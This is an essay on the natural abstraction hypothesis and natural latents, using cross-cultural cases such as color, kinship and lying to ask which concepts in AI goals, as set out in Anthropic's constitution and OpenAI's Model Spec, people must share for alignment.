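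Wentworth replied that people can use different abstractions and still draw them from the same set. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but they could learn it quickly if they saw some. On this view, a mind's surroundings and values affect which abstractions it uses but not which ones are available. Wentworth also expects the set to be roughly discrete, with "no continuum of tree-like abstractions". If that is right, pointing an AI approximately at a human concept would pick out exactly one concept.

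### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more precise version. A latent is an unobserved variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, either part gives no further information about the other:

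P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both. Each half of the box gives the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one half by examining those in the other.

In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. The theorem assumes that they divide the observations into the same two parts and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

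Bob's latent makes the two parts independent, so it must contain everything they have in common, including Alice's natural latent. Conversely, Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must be enough too.

The theorem guarantees a translation, but it does not show that minds will converge. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's leaves out, and each determines the other only if both are natural. The theorem also does not show that a natural latent exists in any given case. An exact one requires a quantity that has the same value in both parts and accounts for everything that links them. Approximate natural latents are easier to find, and Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem holds approximately for them.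 People from different societies may also not meet the condition about predictions, since they have had different experiences and may expect different things.

### Two runs of one coin

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 60 or 40 percent, and someone flips it in two runs of 1,000. Given the bias, the runs are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation. Each run will have about 600 heads or about 400, so an observer can infer the bias from either run almost without error, which satisfies redundancy almost exactly. The bias is therefore almost an exact natural latent. With runs of only ten flips, the observer would misjudge the bias about 27 percent of the time, and redundancy would fail.

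If the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, a run of 1,000 flips usually reveals it to within about 0.03. The bias is still an approximate natural latent, as long as it is specified no more precisely than a run can reveal. Wentworth and Lorell use this version of the coin to study a cruder summary, the median flip, which records only whether heads or tails was more common. Someone who has seen only the second run can nearly always tell which side was more common in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Their mathematics implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

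But the majority fails mediation. If all biases are equally likely at the start, someone who knows only that heads was more common expects about 750 heads in the second run. If they then learn that the first run had 900 heads, they should expect about 900 in the second.

| Summary of the coin | Makes the two runs independent? | Can an observer work it out from either run? |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | Yes | Yes, approximately |
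| Which side is more common | No | Yes, nearly always |
| A full record of the first run | Yes | No |

The cutoff at 50 percent is also arbitrary. An observer could tell about as easily whether the coin lands heads more than 40 percent of the time, because mistakes happen only when the bias is close to the cutoff. Even after a million flips, when Alice and Bob would both know the bias to within about 0.001, they could still choose different cutoffs.

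### Color, kinship and space

A color word resembles the majority in the coin example. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the color of a bicycle, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of a picture. Two patches may each show that the bicycle is green, but if one is lime green, the other probably is too, so "green" leaves out some of what the patches share. The theory gives a reason to expect that different minds will keep track of hue, but not that they will put the border between green and blue in the same place.

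Hue also fits poorly with the claim that abstractions are discrete, because green-like categories form a continuum, each reaching slightly further toward blue. When another commenter made a similar objection, Wentworth compared concepts to the groups that clustering programs find in a scatter of points. The programs draw slightly different boundaries around the groups, but they find the same six, or merge them into three or two.

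The World Color Survey partly fits this picture, since color terms in unrelated languages center on similar colors and many languages merge green with blue. The Berinmo category covering parts of green, yellow and orange fits less well, because it cuts across the usual clusters instead of merging them. If the clusters come from how human eyes work, a machine with different sensors would not necessarily find them.

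Kinship is an easier case because many people in a village can report who is whose parent, which makes the family tree redundant in roughly the sense the theory requires. Kinship terms are functions of the tree and the speaker's place in it. A mind that knows both can work out who is an "uncle" in English and who is a *mama* (mother's brother) in Hindi, but it can't tell whether someone is a *mama* just from knowing that he is an "uncle". The hypothesis gives a reason to expect that people share the tree, but it doesn't explain why Hindi has five words for "uncle".

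An outsider sometimes needs the local category to predict events, such as weddings in a society with cross-cousin marriage. Wentworth accepted in the 2021 discussion that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict distant events. That seems right, but it means that the shared abstractions depend partly on culture, at least for social concepts.

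Spatial frames can be converted exactly. Measuring directions in degrees clockwise from north,

relative direction = absolute direction − direction the speaker faces

Suppose a ball is east of a truck, at a bearing of 90°. Subtracting the direction the speaker faces gives the ball's position in the relative frame. A speaker facing north (0°) gets 90°, or right, while one facing south (180°) gets −90°, or left. Subtracting the direction the truck faces gives the position in the intrinsic frame. The frames therefore carry the same information for anyone who knows which way the speaker and the truck face.

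Converting can be difficult even when it is possible in principle, as the Dutch and Haiǁom children found when they had to switch strategies. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post gave the harder case of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island and follow its position against the stars as they sail. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it may be imaginary. The navigators also had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above.

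### Does the hypothesis predict any of this?

The unique version of the hypothesis predicts that people everywhere have the same concepts. Differences in vocabulary alone do not refute it, but it does not explain the differences in color boundaries that seem to affect memory as well as naming.

The weaker version fits all three cases, perhaps too easily. Its defenders can count a shared concept as convergence and explain differing concepts by saying that each community drew something different from the stock. One critic complained that defenders readily agree that many systems do not converge but don't count this as evidence against the hypothesis.

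To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would have to commit to a prediction first. They could build a simulated world, calculate its natural latents, and let people and several kinds of AI learn to predict it. The hypothesis would be in serious doubt if some learners predicted the world as well as the rest, but no simple calculation could recover the latents from those learners' internal states.

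Word learning offers another test. Wentworth argues that people can learn a word from a handful of examples because there are few candidate concepts. If so, an English speaker should need only a few examples to learn Indonesian *kakak* (an older sibling), but many to find the edge of a Berinmo color category. If both took the same number of examples, that would count against discreteness. It would be worse for the hypothesis if people with similar experience regularly settled on different concepts after seeing the same examples of an everyday object.

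### Gaps in the theory

The most detailed review is *Natural Abstractions* by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023). It separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. The reviewers found the general idea plausible but found no theorem showing that minds converge, that abstractions are discrete or that the summaries are small. The 2025 theorem does not fill this gap, because it covers when translation is possible, not what a learner will learn. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that suffice.

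Another problem is that the result depends on how someone describes the system. Chan and colleagues use the example of two particles. Suppose one is at 9 and the other at 11, or one is at −9 and the other at −11, and all four arrangements are equally likely. You can then work out either particle's position from the other's. But a physicist could instead record the midpoint (10 or −10) and the first position minus the second (2 or −2). These two numbers describe the same arrangements, but neither helps predict the other, so the redundancy disappears.

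Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so every observer has a reason to divide the world into neighboring patches and not to mix distant ones. One reviewer was not fully convinced, because physicists often describe groups of particles by their center of mass. The reply also works better for gases than for social life. When a headman awards a disputed field to his nephew, it is unclear what the parts would be, and people from different societies might not choose the same ones.

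Chan and colleagues also objected that the mathematics doesn't account for how a mind stores its information. A scrambled message can contain everything in the original and still be useless to anyone who cannot unscramble it. Alice's latent could therefore be a function of Bob's that nobody can compute in practice, and knowing that the function exists would be little help to someone trying to read an AI's concepts. Wentworth agreed, and *The Plan* still lists the question of which representations are natural as unsolved.

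Earlier theorems also dealt with infinite distances, but everyday concepts matter at moderate ones. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too. The 2025 paper partly addresses it, since its results apply to finite data and include limits on the errors.

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* worried that a theory that starts from the fact that dogs are things and works backward is circular, because it assumes some of what it should explain. The commenter preferred the example of thermodynamics, which began with observations about heat. But even in thermodynamics, physicists have to choose how coarsely to describe the molecules before they can derive the familiar quantities, and it is debatable whether the gas alone determines that choice.

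The reviewers' complaint about evidence is perhaps the most serious, because Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. After almost two years, the project had produced no major experiments. Wentworth answered that the aim was to find the right theory quickly, and that small experiments on simple image networks had helped. By the end of 2025 the main focus had moved beyond natural latents to finding the next step. One approach is to train several kinds of network on images or video of physical systems and look for what they represent in common.

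### Words, practices and priors

In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that words get their meaning from their use in particular activities, which he called language games. Critics of the hypothesis infer that abstractions also depend on social practices and change with them. For example, "ownership" may mean something different where a community holds land in common than where individuals hold it.

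Defenders reply that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words, and that one word can express different natural abstractions in different contexts. This is a fair answer to evidence from dictionaries, as the case of Swahili *tumbo* shows. But if words are a poor guide to concepts, then the fact that most languages have a word for "water" is also weak evidence that the concept is natural. Wittgenstein's followers can add that what people need to talk about influences which concepts they form.

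Others have suggested that an AI will form human-like abstractions only if it starts from similar assumptions, or priors. Wentworth answers that for a very wide range of priors, enough data will outweigh the differences. This is persuasive for the bias of the coin but much less so for the cutoff, because two observers could sort coins differently and still make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the general problem that models can agree on every observation and still have completely different internal structures. They trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

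They think convergence is the default in practice, partly because babies learn new words from a few examples. But babies have similar brains and learn from adults who already share the concept, so their success is weak evidence about machines. Word learning also isn't always so quick, as the Korean children's trouble with evidential suffixes shows.

### Weaker and rival accounts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted in May 2026, proposes a less ambitious version of the hypothesis, based on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they faced similar pressures, although their ancestors were very different. Minds may converge on an abstraction for the same reason. Their agreement would be real and useful, but it could disappear if a system's design or training changed.

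This version fits the human evidence at least as well. People have similar bodies and needs, so agreement among them does not show that a very different mind would agree. One commenter on the post expects an AI that learns in a small fixed world, such as a chess game, to form concepts much like those of other learners. The commenter expects an AI's concepts to depend more on the order in which it learned things in a game like *Age of Empires*, which players can break down in many ways.

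The theoretical paper *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for structure that different models share by examining whether there is a minimal model of the same behavior. It notes that researchers have often found some convergence between models trained for similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Abram Demski reviewed in *Condensation* (2025), has much the same goal as natural latents, which is to explain how a mind should choose its latents. According to a summary of condensation, the way a model divides into concepts often seems arbitrary and dependent on the learner's priors and other details, a difficulty any such theory has to overcome.

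Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that human concepts change, as when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Hu treats concepts as parts of a record of experience, related so that any missing part can be reconstructed from the others. A division into concepts is natural if describing the parts separately takes few more bits than describing them together. New experience is assigned to the concept that allows the shortest description of it, so boundaries shift and concepts split or merge.

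In Hu's theory, the more experience two people have in common, the more easily they can share a concept. A few examples are enough to explain what an avocado is to someone who knows other fruit, but explaining a horse to people who have never seen one takes far more examples. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect differences between communities, whereas Wentworth's is mostly just compatible with them. Hu's theory is still a formal proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it against data from different languages.

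### Values and the things people value

Wentworth distinguishes people's values from the things they value. Two people may share the concept of freedom but disagree about how much safety to give up for it. In an early discussion, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85 percent that the hypothesis is true and that the things people value are natural abstractions. Wentworth was less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

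Some critics doubt even the first part. A commenter on the 2021 post thought "trees" was a much better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", because ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. A reader of *The Plan* argued similarly that love, humor and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans but less so for a mind with a different design.

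The distinction is also hard to apply to moral words. Wierzbicka's definition of lying includes the idea that people think it is bad, so the concept contains a judgment. An AI could still learn the concept as a fact about people, since knowing what they count as a lie helps predict whom they will blame. But the Mopan also blame people who sincerely say something false. To predict both English speakers and the Mopan well, an AI would need both concepts of a lie, and the theory of natural latents would not determine which one an instruction to be honest refers to.

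## Which concepts an AI's goals need people to share

An AI told to be honest could follow the ordinary English concept of a lie or the Mopan one, which also covers sincere mistakes. If it can learn both, alignment may not require people to share a concept of lying at all. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. An AI's goals contain concepts such as honesty and harm.
2. The AI will pursue what people intended only if it applies these concepts as they do.
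3. It can apply them as people do only if people all apply them in the same way.
4. So people must share the concepts in an AI's goals before anyone can align it.

The goals of a general-purpose assistant contain concepts that people need to share, even when nobody writes them down. Someone who asks for a cheap flight does not want the assistant to pay with a stranger's credit card, so the assistant needs some concept of theft or harm.

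Experimental evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that an AI must apply concepts as people do. In 2023 Rane and colleagues gave the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

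The researchers' solution is to infer what Alice wants together with how she pictures the city:

P(preference, picture | route) ∝ P(route | preference, picture) × P(preference, picture)

Suppose an observer initially thinks that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. Three of the four combinations lead her to the restaurant, and in one of those three she prefers the bakery. After seeing her go to the restaurant, the observer should put the probability that she prefers the bakery at one third. If she later has an open route to the bakery and takes it, that probability rises to one.

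Sunayana Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. One walker ignored shortcuts, so it could reach its preferred goal in only one maze. A program that inferred only preferences confidently misidentified that goal, while a program that also inferred how the walker saw the maze identified it correctly. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70 percent got this case right, and 98 or 99 percent got each of the other three right.

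Misreading someone's picture of the world can be costly. The researchers show that the resulting loss is at most

γ × R × d / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward for one step, d measures how far the person's picture is from reality, and γ is how much future rewards count. If d is 0.01, this limit is 9 percent of the largest possible total reward when γ is 0.9, and 99 percent when γ is 0.99. The same misunderstanding can therefore do more damage in a system that plans further ahead, although these are worst cases.

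The experiment is more about ignorance than about different concepts, since Alice knows what an unlocked building is. The successful program also had information about the shortcuts that the walker lacked, and it accounted for that difference. An AI therefore needs to identify which concept a person is using, but it doesn't have to adopt it.

People may not all need to apply a concept in the same way for an AI to learn it. Catherine Lutz learned as an adult outsider when Ifaluk speakers use *song* and when they use *ngush*, and an AI could learn two concepts of a lie. But it would then need to know whose concept an instruction refers to. The speaker can specify this, or it can be set out in a written definition. If the instruction affects people who had no part in giving it, they may need a say too. A shared concept is the easiest solution because nobody has to choose between different versions.

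### How the dependence varies with the method

One way to give an AI a goal, such as honesty, would be to find the pattern that represents honesty inside the model and direct the model's planning toward it. Anthropic's researchers have changed a model's answers by replacing its features for "small" with features for "hot", but installing a goal would be much harder. This method depends most on the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the model needs a compact representation close to what people mean. It doesn't require everyone to mean the same thing by honesty, but researchers who search for the pattern with English stories about liars will probably find the English concept and may not notice that they have chosen one community's concept over another's.

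Developers also train models on human ratings. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, and a program gives each response a score so that

score of A − score of B = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of raters who prefer A. Suppose 100 raters choose the more honest of two answers. A is confident, sincere and wrong, while B is too vague to be false. Ninety raters choose A because they don't count a sincere mistake as dishonest. Ten apply the Mopan standard and choose B. The difference in scores is log 9, or about 2.2, and a system that always gives the higher-scoring answer will choose A every time. The scores would be the same if the ten raters had the same concept as the others but misread the question. Learning from ratings therefore depends heavily on shared concepts, and the ratings alone don't reveal when raters lack them.

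A written statement of principles can define its terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human text. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI described "Be honest" as a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". OpenAI argued that more intelligent models will still need a written statement, because intelligence alone does not settle trade-offs between values.

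Definitions have to use other words, however. The constitution explains deception partly as creating "false impressions", and whether a sentence creates one depends on what its readers expect. As with color words, people may agree on a concept's central cases and differ at its boundaries. Examples can help if they are close to those boundaries, where OpenAI tries to place them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

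Another approach is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, but only where those wishes agree. Reflection might bring people's concepts closer together, but nobody appears to have tested whether Mopan speakers who thought longer about lying would stop blaming people for sincere mistakes. Someone would also have to decide what counts as good reflection, and communities may differ about that too.

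OpenAI allows only a limited form of this. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". In Pacific societies with norms against guessing at other people's thoughts, some users might object even to the prediction.

### The key terms of two documents

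Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI followed with its new Model Spec on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the five values behind it: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what each value means, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight.

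In the table, a concept must be universal if the goal could fail for people who don't share it. It only needs to be translatable if a definition or some examples can convey it to people who lack a word for it. One community may define it if everyone else only needs to know what that community decided. Honesty and harm each have two rows because their parts have different requirements.

| Concept | Anthropic | OpenAI | Requirement |
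|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty: deception | Never try to create a false impression | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Translatable |
| Honesty: white lies | None, even about an unwanted gift | Be polite, but tell no white lies that amount to flattery (March 2026) | Set by one community |
| Harm: grave | Weigh severity, reversibility and the number of people affected | Respect firm safety boundaries | Universal |
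| Harm: disputed | Weigh psychological, social and other harms | Consider foreseeable consequences | Set by one community |
| Human oversight | Do not undermine people with proper authority to check the AI | Stay correctable and do not evade monitoring or shutdown | Set by one community |
| Human agency | Protect users' reasoning and their right to run their own lives | Help people understand, choose and act for themselves | Translatable |
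| Care | Consider users' long-term wellbeing | Consider those affected, follow social and professional norms, do reliable work | Set by one community |

The concept of deception only needs to be translatable. Mopan and English speakers both count a known falsehood told to deceive as a lie, and a few sentences can explain the cases where they differ. The constitution exempts statements that both speaker and listener know are not the speaker's own view, such as lines in a role-play. The Trobriand category *biga sopa*, which includes joking and speech that nobody vouches for, suggests people elsewhere make a similar distinction. But people may disagree about which remarks belong in this category, so a model has to learn how its users would take a remark.

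The rule against white lies governs the AI's own conduct. Askell and colleagues want Claude to meet a much higher standard of honesty than many people set for each other. A company can set that standard even if no society follows it, as long as users know about it. Some users may find Claude's answers rude, but they will not have misunderstood the rule.

Grave harm is the only concept in the table that needs to be close to universal, because an AI's actions can injure people who never used it and had no chance to correct it. Clark Barrett and colleagues interviewed people in ten societies, who ranked poisoning a well as the most harmful of four acts. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single story. If people disagree about which harms are grave, an AI could avoid whatever any affected group considers a grave harm. This would work for a short list, but a long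 one could leave the AI unable to do much.

The requirement is different for disputed harms, such as an insult to a dead ancestor. Askell and colleagues list users, third parties, non-human beings and society among those an AI could harm, but do not mention the dead. A model could count the relatives' distress as a psychological harm and still leave out the harm they believe the ancestor has suffered. In such cases, the AI has to learn the affected community's concept of harm, but people elsewhere don't need to share it.

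Human oversight can use a concept that one community defines. The constitution's example is a properly authorized person telling Claude to stop. Claude has to recognize the instruction and who may give it, which does not depend on how people on Yasawa think about authority. A shared concept of oversight would not settle people's disagreements about who should have the power to stop an AI. The rule should still be translatable so that outsiders can check whether a company follows it.

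Human agency is harder to judge. Knowing, thinking and wanting are on Wierzbicka and Goddard's list of meanings that every language can express, so a translator could probably explain most of what OpenAI means. The phrase "for themselves" is the difficult part. Anthropic wants Claude to respect decisions within a user's "own life and purview", but decisions about a patient's treatment may belong to the family in one community and only to the patient in another. The classification of agency as translatable is tentative because evidence about words for consent is so scarce.

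What counts as care can vary most between communities, because OpenAI defines it partly by social norms, which are local. The October version dropped an earlier section on loving humanity, which Mowshowitz thinks was a mistake. An English speaker may hear affection in the word "care", while an Ifaluk speaker might expect something closer to *fago*, which includes sadness. An AI can learn what each community expects from someone who cares, even if the communities disagree about the emotion.

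### Honesty about hearsay in Turkish and English

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether Ahmet saw Ali yesterday. The assistant's only evidence is an email in which a colleague, Leyla, says that he did. The assistant estimates an 80 percent chance that she is right. It has been instructed to be honest in the sense of Anthropic's constitution, which requires it to convey exactly as much confidence as it has and not to mislead people, even with true statements.

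| Answer | What it conveys about the evidence | If Leyla was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Ahmet saw Ali" | Nothing | The answer is false |
| *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* | Usually that the speaker witnessed it or is confident | The answer is false |
| *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* | Usually that the speaker heard about it or inferred it | The claim is false, but the suffix warned the user |
| "Leyla wrote that Ahmet saw Ali", in either language | That it comes from Leyla's email | The answer is still true |

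If an assistant has heard from Leyla that Ahmet saw Ali, writing "Ahmet saw Ali" conveys more confidence than it has. A user could also wrongly assume that the assistant checked a calendar or a visitor log. English grammar doesn't require speakers to mark the source of a claim, so the assistant has to add words such as "according to Leyla".

In Turkish, the assistant has to choose a verb form. If it says *gördü* ("saw"), few users would think it had witnessed the event, so they would probably take the form as a sign of confidence. Using this form would not necessarily break Turkish convention, since participants in Karakaş and Şimşek's experiment often used its suffix for secondhand information, especially from reliable sources. A rule that required -mIş for all hearsay would therefore be stricter than ordinary usage.

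*Görmüş* fits the assistant's evidence better, but it doesn't show whether the assistant heard about the meeting or inferred it, and it can express surprise. If the information had come from an official record that the assistant fully trusted, the suffix *-müş* might convey too much doubt.

Honesty here requires the assistant to distinguish seeing something from hearing about it, which even preschool children in both languages can often do. The assistant also needs to know what listeners in each language infer from a verb form. Because the distinction is widely shared and the assistant can learn the conventions, the instruction works in both languages even though the sentences differ.

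An assistant that names Leyla also doesn't have to choose between concepts of a lie. If she was wrong, answering "Ahmet saw Ali" would be a mistake by the English standard and a lie by the Mopan one. "Leyla wrote that Ahmet saw Ali" would still be true, so it should be acceptable by both. But an AI learned nearly all it knows from other people's text, and if it marked all of that as hearsay, users would soon ignore the marking. It would do better to name its source when the source is specific, the claim is uncertain or the user may think the AI has checked it.

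### The case that people need not share concepts

People use many concepts they did not grow up with. Hu compares passing on a concept to planting a small seed that grows in a shared world. One line in a dictionary is often enough to match "horse" with the Chinese word for it, because speakers of both languages have seen horses. Honesty and care would need a longer explanation, but developers can write one.

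People also adjust their concepts to each other as they talk. Rane and colleagues observed in 2024 that two people can discuss apples without trouble even if one is thinking of a sweet red apple and the other of a sour green one. With "love" or "democracy", using the same word may not be enough, but people can still discuss what they mean by it.

*Alignment Games* describes how an AI could do the same. For example, someone might ask for a poster that is more appealing to a five-year-old, imagining bold shapes and less text, and the AI might produce bright colors and cartoons. The AI would then state which features it thought the request was about. The requester could add that the amount of text matters, or ask it to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party. The aim is enough agreement for the task, which is easier to reach than identical concepts. The paper offers a design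 framework but no experiment showing how well it works, and misunderstanding a request for a poster usually does less harm than misunderstanding one for medical advice.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a reason to doubt that conversation can ever settle what a word means. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which. Rane and colleagues conclude that fluent use of a language does not show that an AI has the same concepts as people. They also argue that an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist could not productively discuss "motion", because the word belongs to a different theory for each.

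These examples are less damaging than they seem. If two meanings of "gavagai" never lead to different actions, an AI that confuses them does no harm. Aristotle's "motion" is hard for a modern physicist to grasp, but historians have learned it and can explain it to others. Quine's problem is serious when two meanings match in every case anyone has tried but differ in a new one. An AI that acts in unfamiliar situations will meet more of these cases than most people do.

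### One model for many people

Conversation can resolve a difference in meaning only if someone notices it. If a user and an AI both use the word "harm" without trouble, neither has a reason to ask what the other means. Someone who requests a poster can see that it has too many cartoons, but a user may never find out that an AI gave no weight to an insult to the dead. An AI agent may also act before anyone has a chance to correct it.

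The problem grows when one model serves people in many societies. A person who misunderstands a neighbor's use of a word makes a local mistake, but a model can repeat that mistake in every conversation where the word comes up. Its training also draws more on some of the people it serves than on others. The models that Farid and colleagues tested agreed much better with English speakers' moral judgments than with Hindi speakers'.

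Research on pluralistic alignment studies how AI can serve people with different values instead of fitting a single average. A model could describe several reasonable views, or adopt the one a user asks for. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to find out where people would accept a single set of defaults. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. An AI model instructed to apply the Model Spec ranked the same responses.

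People agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political, sexual and graphic content, and on criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in response.

The result is encouraging for honesty, but it is weak evidence of a universal concept. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that applied the Spec had also learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. People can also agree on most responses even if their concepts differ in uncommon cases. If 5 percent of the prompts involved a sincere mistake, and English and Mopan speakers disagreed about all of those but no others, they would still agree 95 percent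 of the time.

OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of defaults, each for a different perspective. For now, users and developers can change most of the Spec's rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). That helps people who know what they want to change, but someone who doesn't realize that the model's concept of harm differs from their own will probably leave the default alone.

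### Different concepts or different values

Researchers need to know whether two people want different things or only mean different things by a word. They can check by replacing the disputed word with a description and asking again. Suppose a clinic's AI must get consent from a child's father, in a community where "father" also covers the father's brothers. The AI accepts an uncle's signature, and the clinic objects. Someone then asks whether the man who signs must be the child's parent. If everyone says yes, they had the same aim and differed only in what they meant by "father".

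Lying is different, because the disagreement would presumably remain without the word "lie". Suppose Rosa gives someone the wrong time for a bus but believes that it is right. If asked only whether she deserves blame, the Mopan would presumably still say yes and many English speakers no, so they differ about blame as well as about what a lie is. A dispute about insulting the dead may also remain without the word "harm", because one side thinks that people can wrong the dead and the other doesn't. The test is not perfect, since people may also understand the words in the new description differently.

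*Alignment Games* uses a broader definition of conceptual misalignment, which includes differences in how much weight two people give to the same consideration. By that definition, the two villagers who disagreed about the headman's nephew had different concepts, although both recognized the favor to a relative and the unfairness to the other family. This definition may be useful for designing posters, where the AI only has to find out what one person wants. It is less useful when an AI serves people who disagree, because explaining a word doesn't settle how much family loyalty should count against fairness.

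The program that watched the maze walkers mistook a gap in a walker's knowledge for a preference. An AI could also make the opposite mistake, treating a real disagreement as confusion and continuing to explain its definition of harm to someone who understands it and rejects it. In OpenAI's survey, the differences over sexual content look more like disagreements about values, since people who would allow a sexual story and people who would refuse it presumably both recognize it as sexual. The differences over pseudoscience are harder to classify, because people may disagree about what counts as pseudoscience as well as about how an AI should treat it. Participants explained their rankings, in their native language if they wished, and researchers could check those explanations for differences in concepts.
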